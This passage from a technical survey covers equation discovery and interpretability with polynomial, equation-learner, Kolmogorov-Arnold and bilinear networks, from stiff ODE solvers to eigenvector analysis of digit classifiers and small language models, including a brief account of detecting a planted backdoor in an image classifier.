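dy₁/dt = −10,000y₁ + 100y₂²

dy₂/dt = y₁ − y₂ − y₂²

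With the trapezoid solver and 145 points, the coefficient of y₁ in the second equation came out as −2.41 instead of 1, probably because y₁ settles almost immediately to about 0.01y₂². After that, a y₁ term looks just like a small y₂² term. If we replace y₁ by 0.01y₂² in the recovered equation, the total coefficient of y₂² is −0.983, close to the true −0.99. The formula therefore predicts well as long as y₁ follows y₂, but someone who read it as a mechanism would wrongly conclude that y₁ suppresses y₂ instead of promoting it. With 4,376 points, the coefficient of y₁ was 0.999.

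The largest test was HIRES, a standard model of eight chemicals involved in a plant's response to light. Fronk and Petzold simulated 20 experiments with different starting concentrations and trained the network with Radau5. The recovered model has 360 terms instead of the true 24, but its coefficients for the true terms are mostly accurate. In the first equation, they are −1.71007, 0.4314 and 8.3202, where the true values are −1.71, 0.43 and 8.32. That equation also has a true constant of only 0.0007, while the recovered formula contains a spurious term with a coefficient of 0.041, so deleting small coefficients would remove the real constant before the spurious term.

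Solving an equation at every step takes a lot of computation, so in a second paper from 2024, Fronk and Petzold tried a solver that needs less, called integrating factor Euler. It treats the linear part of the equations exactly and approximates only the rest. From just ten data points, it recovered the coefficient −10,000 to numerical precision. On a linear system of ten variables with 17 data points, it found 4.997 for a coefficient of 5, where backward Euler found 278. These results are less impressive than they look, because the solver is exact on linear equations.

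The stiff Van der Pol oscillator was a better test, and training on it succeeded with integrating factor Euler but failed with the implicit solvers. Integrating factor Euler is only first-order accurate, so halving the step only halves the error. In 2024 Fronk and Petzold found no stable solver of this kind with higher accuracy. They later introduced rational Taylor series methods, which are second- and third-order accurate and require solving only one set of linear equations per step.

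Even with these solvers, a stiff system remains hard to learn from widely spaced data. In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations*, Fronk and Petzold (2025) study how much a solver's output changes when the coefficient of a fast process changes. Training depends on this sensitivity, and they prove that it shrinks towards zero as the process gets faster, for every one-step solver that is stable on stiff systems (A-stable). For most such solvers, making the process ten times faster reduces the sensitivity about a hundredfold. Skip connections and normalisation, the usual remedies for vanishing gradients, do not help because the problem arises in the solver rather than the network.

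Fronk and Petzold call this a fundamental limitation of the solvers, but they point out that the exact solution has the same property, and its sensitivity falls even faster. If a process ends long before the next measurement, that measurement contains almost no information about whether the process took a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second. A better solver cannot restore this information, so the scientist has to measure sooner or more often.

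The earlier paper *Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) rescaled the equations and changed how gradients are computed. Its method learned two standard chemistry problems, ROBER and POLLU. Fronk and Petzold object that rescaling avoids stiffness instead of dealing with it. Avoiding it may be good enough for a user modeling a single system.

### Measured data

All the data in these polynomial network tests came from simulations. *Discovering How Ice Crystals Grow Using Neural ODE's and Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses real measurements, 290 records of the mass of growing ice crystals, but finds its formulas post hoc. It replaces unknown parts of a growth equation with neural networks and trains them on all the records at once, assuming that one physical model covers every crystal. PySR then searches for formulas that match the trained networks.

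With real crystals, there is no true equation to help choose between PySR's short, rough candidates and its long, accurate ones, and the choice can go wrong. On the noisy data from Ioannou and colleagues' simulated bacteria, some candidates had an error about a quarter lower than 1.41 − λ, the incomplete formula that PySR scored highest. But those candidates divide by the variable φ, and the true equation contains no division. Without the true equation, their lower error would have been a reason to prefer them.

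## When the system is not a polynomial

In the other tests on known equations, a polynomial network could represent the true system exactly. Fronk and Petzold also tried a system for which no polynomial is exact:

dx/dt = cos(y)

dy/dt = −sin(x)

They started it at x = 0.5 and y = 1, recorded 200 points up to time 40, and trained a tanh network and polynomial networks of degree 4, 5, 6 and 15. They then compared the learned vector fields with the true one, which is a repeating grid of cells. In each cell, the arrows circulate around a centre. Fronk and Petzold call these patterns spirals, although the exact paths are closed loops, because sin(y) − cos(x) is constant along each path. The tanh network learned only one spiral, presumably the one the data follow. The only polynomial network whose field they show is the one of degree 6. It was also inaccurate, but it roughly reproduced the arrangement,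 including further spirals.

A formula read from this network cannot be the law, because the law contains a cosine. The standard polynomial for a cosine is the start of its power series,

1 − y²/2 + y⁴/24 − y⁶/720

At y = 1 this gives 0.54028, close to the cosine's value of 0.54030. At y = 6 it gives −27.8, whereas the cosine is 0.96, so a model with this formula would move x in the wrong direction at 29 times the correct speed.

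Training would not arrive at these coefficients anyway, because it fits the whole range of the data and the power series is only accurate near zero. In this test y runs from about −4.4 to 1.3. Over that range, the following polynomial stays within 0.01 of cos(y):

1.0031 + 0.0066y − 0.5127y² − 0.0125y³ + 0.0460y⁴ + 0.00586y⁵

| y | cos(y) | Power series up to y⁶ | Polynomial fitted to the range of the data |
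|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| −4 | −0.654 | −2.022 | −0.651 |
| 6 | 0.960 | −27.8 | 85.1 |

The fitted polynomial is misleading, even though every coefficient is legible and anyone can trace its predictions by hand. It suggests one process that grows with the square of y and another that grows with the fourth power, but neither exists. Few readers would recognise a cosine in it. Pruning also causes a large error here, because a threshold of 0.01 deletes the y⁵ term and changes the value at y = −4 from −0.65 to about 5.4.

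The fitted polynomial extrapolates a short way beyond the data. It crosses zero at y = 1.62, close to the cosine's zero at 1.57. A matching polynomial for sin(x) crosses at x = 3.19 instead of 3.14. Together, these zeros put the neighbouring centre in nearly the right place, which may be how the degree-six network found additional spirals. But the fitted polynomial's next zero is at y = 2.5, where the cosine has none.

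### What each kind of network can approximate

Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as accurately as we like. The same is true for functions of several variables. Greater accuracy generally requires a higher degree. On the interval from −π to π, the best quadratic approximation to the cosine has a maximum error of 0.31. The maximum error falls to about 0.03 for degree four and about 0.001 for degree six.

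In a polynomial network, the depth limits the degree. A single hidden layer that squares its weighted sums computes a quadratic however many units it has, because a sum of quadratics is a quadratic. Its error on the cosine therefore never falls below 0.31. A Π-net with six layers can reach at most degree six. Tanh networks don't have this limit, because tanh is not a polynomial. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with almost any activation function that is not a polynomial, including ones with jumps. A network with a polynomial activation function cannot approximate some of these continuous functions, however wide it is.

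So tanh networks are the more general approximators at a fixed depth, and a modeller who only wants accurate predictions inside the training region has little reason to prefer a polynomial for a system like this one. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the approximation, and neither applies outside the region. Raising the polynomial's degree can even increase the error there. Continuing the power series for the cosine to degree 14 improves the value at y = 6 from −27.8 to 0.84, but at y = 12 the series gives −5,866.

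### Beyond the data

Far from the data, a tanh network's output approaches a constant in almost every direction, while a nonconstant polynomial grows without bound. Neither reproduces a cosine there, but the error in the tanh network's output stays bounded, and a forecast from the network drifts away in a straight line.

Many real quantities level off. A predator can eat only so much, so ecologists often replace the term xy in the predator-prey equations with xy/(1 + x). Each predator then eats x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 as prey become plentiful. Suppose we have data for x between 0 and 3. The quadratic 0.625x − 0.125x² stays within 0.09 of the true curve over that range. At x = 10, however, the true value is 0.91 and the quadratic gives −6.25, so the model wrongly predicts that abundant prey make the predator population shrink. A tanh network would correctly level off here, although it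 may do so at the wrong value.

Gonzalez (2026), in *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery*, models oscillators with an equation in which one unknown curve describes friction and another describes stiffness. Gonzalez reports that earlier research found polynomials can extrapolate such curves poorly, particularly when the true curves approach a constant outside the data. The paper does not retest this, and all its simulations stay inside the training range. Gonzalez also points out that each unknown curve depends on a single variable, so the modeller can plot it and check whether its continuation is physically plausible. This check works for neural networks as well as polynomials and requires no formula, but it becomes much harder when a function has several interacting inputs.

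### Networks with sines, products and ratios

Fronk and Petzold conclude that researchers need interpretable networks with trigonometric, exponential and other functions. Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert had already introduced one in 2016, the equation learner (EQL). Its layers compute weighted sums as usual, but then one unit may take the sine of its sum, another may pass its sum through unchanged, and a third may multiply two sums. A penalty during training shrinks unneeded weights, and pruning removes them, leaving a formula.

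A single cosine unit represents dx/dt = cos(y) exactly, with a weight of 1 and no bias. If training finds that weight, the model is right for every y, but it may not find it. Suppose the target is sin(x) for x between −10 and 10, and one unit computes sin(bx). The mean squared error is zero at b = 1. If training starts at b = 2, it stops near b = 1.8 with an error of 0.88, because the error rises to about 1.18 around b = 1.5 before it falls to zero. Predicting zero everywhere would give a lower error, 0.48. A polynomial's squared error has no such humps, because it has a single minimum as a function of the coefficients.

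Division causes a similar problem. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) analyses the target 1/x and the model 1/(x + a), which is correct when a = 0. Each data point contributes a/(x(x + a)³) to the gradient, up to a constant factor. At a = 0.5, the point x = −1 contributes 4, which moves a towards zero, and the point x = −0.25 contributes −128, which moves it away. When summed over the data, these contributions can cancel or point in the wrong direction. Some earlier equation learners avoided this by requiring the denominator to keep one sign, but then they could not represent 1/x.

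Garmaev and colleagues allow the weights to be complex numbers during training and use only the real part of the output. With a complex a, training can adjust a without the denominator passing through zero at any data point. A small penalty keeps the imaginary parts of the weights small. Complex numbers also allow logarithms of negative values, as in SAMPAT, and here they allow square roots of negative values too.

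They trained on 128 points between −2 and 2 and tested from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. Four of their ten targets are ratios with at least one pole, a point where the denominator is zero, inside the training range. The table gives the mean squared error outside the training range.

| Target | PySR | SINDy | Equation learner with division | Complex equation learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear over linear, one variable | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 6.5 | 1,800 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
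| Linear over linear, two variables | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 210 | 71,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Quadratic over quadratic, one pole | 2.1 | 33 | 84 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Quadratic over quadratic, two poles | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 40 | 7.9 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Complex weights solve the training problem for these ratios. PySR was more accurate on two of the four, and its formulas were shorter, averaging 15 to 21 symbols compared with the network's 27 to 37. Garmaev and colleagues do not count exact recoveries, because equivalent formulas can be hard to match automatically. Instead, they treat low error outside the training range as indirect evidence of exact recovery. None of the ten targets contains a sine or cosine, which Garmaev and colleagues say remain difficult over wide ranges unless training starts close to the answer, so it is unclear whether this network would do any better on Fronk and Petzold's system.

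They also applied the method to measurements from a vibrating steel beam with removable masses. The formula located the two main resonances and tracked how they shifted as masses were removed, but the predicted peaks were too low. The modellers had written the resonance terms in advance, so the network learned only how each resonance frequency depends on the missing mass.

In *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026) test another equation learner. They train a large network, prune the connections that contribute least, retrain, and repeat. On 31 physics equations from the AI-Feynman benchmark, all the learned formulas explained more than 99% of the variance in test data, but only 19 had the structure of the true equation. They add that PySR often recovers the exact structure more reliably.

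Some of the 12 misses are harmless. For β(1 + α cos θ), the extra terms were negligible, and deleting some of them improved the fit. Other misses do matter, such as the one for μ(1 + χ)B, which is a polynomial with two terms, μB and μχB. The network gave these terms coefficients of 0.793 and 1.328 instead of 1. It also added several other terms, two of which mattered about as much to the fit as μB did. A richer set of operations therefore does not guarantee a better formula, even when the correct formula is simple.

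Jacobson and colleagues also tried a problem without a known equation, the energy of 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals as a function of a single angle. Different runs of PySR produced formulas with different combinations of roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, and these formulas explained between 60% and 93% of the variance in test data. The equation learner produced another formula, which explained 79%. Jacobson and colleagues suggest treating the terms of such formulas as hypotheses to test in new experiments.

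### Ratios of polynomials

*Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) replaces the weighted sums in an equation learner with ratios of polynomials. The user can still add functions such as sine and exponential between layers. A ratio can level off, so the network can represent x/(1 + x). To keep the theory manageable, the paper requires denominators to stay positive, which excludes poles.

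Their tests include seven standard systems, and they chose the operations for each system to suit its true equations. They report the best formula from 15 runs and give no recovery rate. For a predator equation with levelling off, y(x/(x + 1) − 0.075y), the network returned

(−0.70xy + 0.05xy² + 0.05y²) / (−0.71x − 0.70)

Dividing the top and bottom by −0.70 gives very nearly the true equation, so the formula is correct, but a reader has to rearrange it to see that. The equations for an object in a shearing flow combine ratios with sines and cosines, and even the best formulas for them were long and inaccurate.

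Adding operations that the system doesn't need can also make the network succeed less often. Morina and colleagues compared three versions of the network on a model of a chemical reaction that contains the term u²v. The version with polynomials of degree two could not express the term, and the one with degree three worked best. The version that also had sines and a denominator succeeded only with nearly complete measurements, and in fewer runs, probably because it had more formulas to search. Choosing the operations, like choosing the degree of a polynomial network, therefore requires the modeller to know something about the answer already.

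### Symbolic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded box can be built from addition and functions of one variable. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) learn these one-variable functions, usually as curves made of polynomial pieces. We can plot each curve, but according to *Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026), the complete formula can be as hard to read as that of a standard network.

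Their version selects a function for each unit from a list that includes x², sine and exponential. Each unit starts with a weighted mixture of the whole list. Training gradually concentrates the weights until each unit keeps one function, and then adjusts the remaining constants. This produces a closed formula without a separate fitting step. If the weights concentrate too early, a unit may keep the wrong function, so Faroughi and colleagues trained these weights more slowly than the others in their experiments with differential equations.

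For the target x², the network selected x in its first layer and x² in its second, with a relative error of about 0.001%. For the second target, sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), it selected sines, a cosine, a square and the function 1/(1 + x²), with an error of 0.8%. These are the right functions, but the network combines them incorrectly. The target multiplies a sine by a ratio, while the network puts sines inside a cosine and inside a ratio. Faroughi and colleagues fairly call this a meaningful approximation, but a reader could not recover the target formula from it.

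Another of their experiments shows that the chosen functions may mean little. The equation's solution is sin³(6x) on any interval. When trained on the interval from −2 to 2, the network chose a mixture of sines, cosines, exponentials, squares and linear functions, but from −4 to 4 it chose mostly sines and cosines. Both versions were accurate to within 1%. Faroughi and colleagues interpret the change as progress towards the right functions, but it also means that two accurate models of the same solution had different formulas. They give no recovery rates and say that the method does not fully solve extrapolation. In their Van der Pol oscillator test, they supplied the form of the equations, and the network only estimated three constants and approximated the trajectory.

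### Formulas that a network can express but not find

Morina and colleagues prove a guarantee for networks with ratios and added functions. It applies to partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. If the network can express a law that fits the system, then as the measurements become complete and their noise vanishes, the best-fitting networks approach laws consistent with the observed solution, favouring those with the smallest penalty on the weights. If only one law is consistent with the solution, they approach that law.

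Morina and colleagues tried this on two simple equations. Write u_t for the rate of change of u in time and u_x for its slope in space. For data from u_t = u + 2u_x, where the law is unique, the network returned

u_t = 1.006u − 0.005u_x² + 2.116u_x − 0.535

The main terms are right, but the constant −0.535 is spurious. It matters little in data where the slope reaches 20, but where u and its slope are both zero, the formula predicts a decline although the true rate is zero. In the second example, the solution is e^(x − t), which satisfies both u_t = −u and u_t = −u_x. The first equation describes decay in place, and the second describes a wave moving to the right. The network returned −0.982u − 0.016u_x, which is close to the first. A penalty on the size of the coefficients gives no reason to prefer that equation, since both have a single coefficient of −1.

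The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network. Gupta and LaGrow (2026) show in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* that this assumption can be far from true. They build every formula from one operation, e^a − ln(b), arranged in a tree with three levels. Each input of the operation can be the constant 1, a variable or the result from the level below. As in Symbolic-KAN, the network starts with a mixture of these options for each input and later keeps only one.

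Gupta and LaGrow compared architectures that differ in where the variables can enter the tree. The first allows x at every level and y only at the bottom, and the second allows both only at the bottom. The first can express every formula the second can, and more. On one target, the first recovered the exact formula in all 64 runs, but the second did so in only 17% of its runs. On another target, the first failed in all 64 runs, but the second succeeded in 99.6% of its runs. No architecture recovered a target with two equally deep branches in any of 3,776 runs.

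One likely reason is that the operation's output is very sensitive to a, because e^a grows quickly, and much less sensitive to b when b is large. Variables that enter through b may therefore receive too little training signal. Gupta and LaGrow measured gradients that partly fit this explanation, but they do not claim to have proved it.

Most failures occurred when each mixture was reduced to a single option. The mixtures fitted the data well in 77% of 5,376 runs, but only 32% of runs still did after this step. A polynomial network doesn't need to make such choices during training, because it can keep every term up to its degree and let the modeller delete terms afterwards. This probably helps explain why Fronk and Petzold's network reliably found the same quartic.

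Gupta and LaGrow suggest training several architectures and keeping the formula with the lowest error on new data. On the three combinations of target and operation where they could compare this with a single architecture, the recovery rate rose from 34.4% to 50.1%. For the current through a diode, which follows an exponential law, the second architecture failed in all 32 runs because it cannot express the formula. Choosing between two other architectures recovered the formula in 28 of the 32 runs.

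These rates come from noise-free data and small trees, and they depend on more than the architecture. The two architectures used different starting weights, and giving one the other's starting weights cut its success on one target from 84% to zero. Adding a fourth level to the tree cut one recovery rate from 99.6% to 0.8%. Choosing the formula with the lowest error on new data worked unusually well because the errors of correct and incorrect formulas differed by a factor of about 100,000. Noise would narrow that gap, and a wrong formula could then have the lowest error.

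## Reading a single multiplicative layer with many inputs

With two populations, a reader can go through every coefficient. A quadratic in the 784 pixels of a small image has more than 300,000, and most of them concern just one pair of pixels. Nobody would learn much from reading them one at a time, so researchers look for patterns in them instead. They have mostly done this with bilinear layers, the kind that Sharkey proposed for language models. A bilinear layer computes

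(Wx) * (Vx)

where W and V are tables of weights and * is the Hadamard product. Output weights then add up the products. This is one multiplication step of a Π-net without the skip connection, so every output is a quadratic.

Sharkey argues that bilinear layers are easier to interpret because their output is a sum over pairs of inputs, so we can study each pair separately and add up the results. In a standard layer, what one input contributes can depend on all the others at once.

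### The interaction matrix

The interaction matrix for an output is a square table of its coefficients, with a row and a column for every input. Each unit that multiplies two weighted sums, w·x and v·x, has its own table with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. The interaction matrix is the sum of these tables, each multiplied by its unit's weight for that output.

The smallest interesting case is a unit that multiplies x by y. Its matrix is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], with the 1 in row x and column y. If we swap W and V, the 1 moves to row y and column x, and the unit still computes xy. So does a layer with the matrix [[0, 7], [−6, 0]], because 7xy − 6yx = xy. Only the sum of the two mirrored entries matters, and we may as well divide it equally:

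[[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]]

This is the symmetric part of all three matrices. The part we discarded has opposite numbers in mirrored positions, so it contributes zero for every input. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) explains that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts are equal, and the same holds for polynomials of higher degree. The symmetric matrix contains the same information as the list of coefficients, in a form that suits linear algebra.

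Without biases, a bilinear layer has only quadratic terms. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so it adds linear and constant terms. With the inputs 1, x and y, the matrix for the prey equation 1.5x − xy has 0.75 in both positions for the pair 1 and x, −0.5 in both positions for the pair x and y, and zeros elsewhere.

### Eigenvectors

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor, which can be negative. A symmetric matrix for d inputs has d eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and they turn the output into a sum of squares:

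output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Here v·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the squares of the weights in each v add up to one. The matrix for xy has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors along x + y and x − y, so we get back the difference of two squares that squaring units use to multiply:

xy = 0.5((x + y)/√2)² − 0.5((x − y)/√2)²

With two prey and one predator, this gives 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.

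For such a small formula, the new version is harder to read than the old one. The prey equation becomes roughly

0.451(x − 0.555y + 0.832)² − 0.451(x + 0.555y − 0.832)²

which is correct, but breeding and predation are now mixed together in both terms. Like the coefficients, the eigenvectors also depend on the units.

Eigenvectors are more useful when there are many inputs of the same kind, such as pixels. Each eigenvector then assigns a weight to every pixel, so we can display it as a picture. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few pictures describe most of what the layer does. If we ignore the eigenvalues below 0.01 in absolute value, the output changes by at most 0.01 times the squared length of the input.

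### Digits and clothing

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network. Theirs reduces the pixels to a shorter list of weighted sums (512 in one example), applies one bilinear layer, and then gives each of the ten classes a score. They calculated an interaction matrix for each class, found its eigenvectors and converted these back into pictures.

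Each picture has areas of positive and negative weight. The formula squares the weighted sum, so an image gets a large value if it matches either the positive or the negative areas, but the two cancel if it matches both. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a match raises or lowers the score.

For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but one responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. For clothing, the eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

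*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, kept only the ten largest eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. A hundred eigenvectors, each viewable as a picture, therefore classify the digits nearly as well as about three million coefficients.

The pictures are also fairly stable. Pearce and colleagues retrained the networks from new random weights and compared the top eigenvectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network. For two random lists of 784 numbers, it would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, although any two pictures of pen strokes are probably more similar than that.

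A separate group obtained similar pictures from a network that is not quite polynomial. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) applied a mild activation function to one side of the product to improve performance, and accuracy on clothing images rose from 84.6% to 86.2%. They calculated eigenvectors from the weights as before, and the most important ones had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear network. But their layer divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so the sum of squares no longer equals the layer's output.

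### Finding a rule, a flaw and a backdoor

A better test is whether the reader learns something new from the pictures. In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged researchers to work out how a network had learned to label digit images "true" or "false". The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture. The researchers who solved it needed the data, a hint and several methods.

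The eigenvector method does not work on Casper's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task. The matrix for "true" minus "false" had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector closely resembled the hidden picture of a 1. The few other visible eigenvectors seemed to reflect slight overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation (training adjustments that discourage overfitting).

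The result is impressive, but the rule suits the method unusually well. A squared weighted sum is large for both a picture and its negative, and a bias can supply the threshold. The network could therefore express the answer almost exactly, as in the tests of polynomial networks on polynomial equations. A rule that combined several pictures in a more complicated way would be a harder test.

The pictures can also show overfitting. In digit networks trained without regularisation, some eigenvectors had large weights near the edge of the image, where there is almost never any ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed these weights. Pearce and colleagues confirmed that the flaw affected the network's behaviour. Without running the network, they used the eigenvectors to design a faint pattern meant to make it misread images as a chosen digit. The pattern changed only edge pixels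 used in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding it to test images caused this misreading more often than adding scrambled versions did.

Noise therefore makes the network easier to read as well as more robust. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that it also raised accuracy, from 98.05% to 98.34%. The clear pictures thus come partly from training with noise, not just from the bilinear layer.

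Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a flaw in a bilinear network and then looked for it. They trained the network on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on a tenth of the images and all the stamped images labelled 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%.

They then compared versions of the network saved before and after this change. They measured the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher number means the groups differ more clearly.

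| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Symmetric parts, all digits | 0.24 |
| Symmetric parts, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only for someone who already knows about the diamond. Someone with a version of the network from before the change can compare the weights instead, which requires no images. This shows that the network recognises a 9 differently, but not what the trigger looks like.

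### Exact terms and uncertain labels

For a bilinear layer, the full sum of squares exactly equals the layer's output for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. But calling one of the terms "the top stroke of a 5" is an interpretation, which can be wrong.

For the digit 1, for example, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector in the earlier paper were all 4s. The network does not mistake every 4 for a 1, probably because the top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image and cancels the effect. Labelling the positive eigenvector "detects 1s" would be wrong, and a reader has to look at both eigenvectors together to see what they do. Another eigenvector for the same digit has two meanings, since its positive and negative areas show 1s that slant in different ways.

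Labels for the positive terms can also leave out the reason for a decision. Pearce and colleagues describe a badly drawn 5 for which the positive terms favoured 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative terms counted against 5 much less than against 6 and 8.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues warn in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) that labels for a network's parts may not reflect what the parts do unless someone checks them against behaviour. They propose that an explanation of a part should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part computes, within some tolerance. "The top stroke of a 5" would probably fail this test, because it omits the stroke's thickness, where it may lie and what cancels it.

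Another problem is that eigenvectors must be at right angles, and the features that a network uses may not be. Suppose a layer computes x² + (x + y)². The two natural features are x and x + y, but the eigenvectors give

2.618(0.851x + 0.526y)² + 0.382(0.526x − 0.851y)²

This is the same function, but neither term is one of the original features. If two eigenvalues are equal, as in x² + y², even the eigenvectors are not unique.

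In the image networks, the eigenvectors are at right angles in the space of weighted sums that enter the bilinear layer, not in the space of pixels. We could rescale those sums and adjust W and V to compensate. The network would compute the same scores, with the same number of positive and negative terms, but the eigenvectors would generally turn into different pictures. The pictures are therefore less firmly determined than the coefficients, although the similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs suggests that this causes little trouble in practice.

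Sometimes the layer's own units are easier to read than its eigenvectors. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on a sum of two interactions, one between input groups A and B and the other between B and C. In the bilinear network, each active unit specialised in one interaction. Removing units erased nearly all of the first interaction but preserved more than 90% of the accuracy on the second. In a ReLU network, most units responded to all three groups, and removing them damaged both interactions.

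Nema and colleagues also compared bilinear and tanh networks on addition modulo 97, in which 96 + 2 gives 1. A tanh network has no interaction matrix in its weights, so they made its tables by running it on every pair of numbers. The correct table for each answer consists of 97 waves of equal strength. The bilinear network's tables had about as much variety as 33 equal waves. The tanh network's tables were more varied, which Nema and colleagues attribute to noise. They caution that these tasks have a known algebraic structure and that the same advantage may not appear with images or text.

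### Inside a language model

To get an interaction matrix, the reader has to choose an output, such as one of the ten digits in a digit classifier or a possible next word in a single-layer language model. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues examined the word "swim" in such a language model, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Their first eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb. After they subtracted the average for nine other verbs, the eigenvectors were more specific. One responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water in which nobody swims, such as puddles and baths. The largest positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which a verb can follow, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" may be the start of "swimsuit".

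Deeper models are harder to read because a middle layer outputs hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning. Sharkey notes that the choice of directions in such a space is always somewhat arbitrary. One option is to compute the directions with the largest effect from the weights. In a digit network, the first of these directions separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. In language models, Pearce and colleagues instead use sparse autoencoders to choose directions.

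A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the values that a layer produces while the model processes text. It learns a long list of directions, or features, and reconstructs each set of values from a few of them (30 at a time in this study). Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that this assumes every feature has a meaning, when some may only serve the autoencoder's training objective.

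Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters. One feature in a middle layer is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. The feature's interaction matrix has large entries for pairs that combine a negation feature with a feature that predicts negative words. Neither kind of feature has much effect alone. If the model was going to predict "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer switches the prediction to "good".

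The matrix has two outstanding eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. This is the same pattern as for xy, whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. If a and b are the directions halfway between the two eigenvectors, these two terms add up to

1.28ab − 0.02a² − 0.02b²

so the circuit is almost a pure product, which is large only when both factors are present.

However, this is a simplified version of the feature. The output of the two terms has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, which corresponds to 44% of the variance. On text where the feature is active, the correlation is 0.76. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a readable circuit can exist, but not how common such circuits are.

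They therefore measured many features in three models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, the largest with 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These correlations cover only text on which the feature is active, so they don't penalize a formula that wrongly predicts activity elsewhere. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower when a feature is inactive.

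The figures also depend on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time and approximated their features with two eigenvectors each:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

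The language model's weights were the same in every row. Someone who used the first autoencoder would have concluded that the layer's features are too complicated for two eigenvectors to capture, and could hardly have detected the mistake from the reconstruction error. Longer training evidently produces directions that fit the layer better, but the correlation was still rising when the experiment ended.

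Two autoencoders may also divide the same layer differently. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders with quadratic features, trained on the language model Qwen 3.5. Individual features agreed by 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse features. The overall space that the features covered agreed by more than 90% when the settings were similar. If ordinary sparse autoencoders behave similarly, two researchers could calculate the same bilinear layer's interaction matrices without error and still describe different circuits because they chose different outputs to analyse.

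## Deep polynomial networks and language models

A deep network's final outputs are scores for digits or words, so their meaning is clear, unlike that of the values in its middle layers. In a polynomial network, we can calculate from the weights alone how much each internal direction contributes to those scores.

Deep polynomial networks are hard to write out as formulas because the degree doubles with each stacked bilinear layer. A three-layer network for greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has fewer than a million weights, but its degree is eight and each of its scores has about 3 × 10¹⁹ coefficients. Nobody expands such a network, so researchers keep the weights in factored form and look for questions they can answer without expanding the polynomial.

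### Finding the directions that matter

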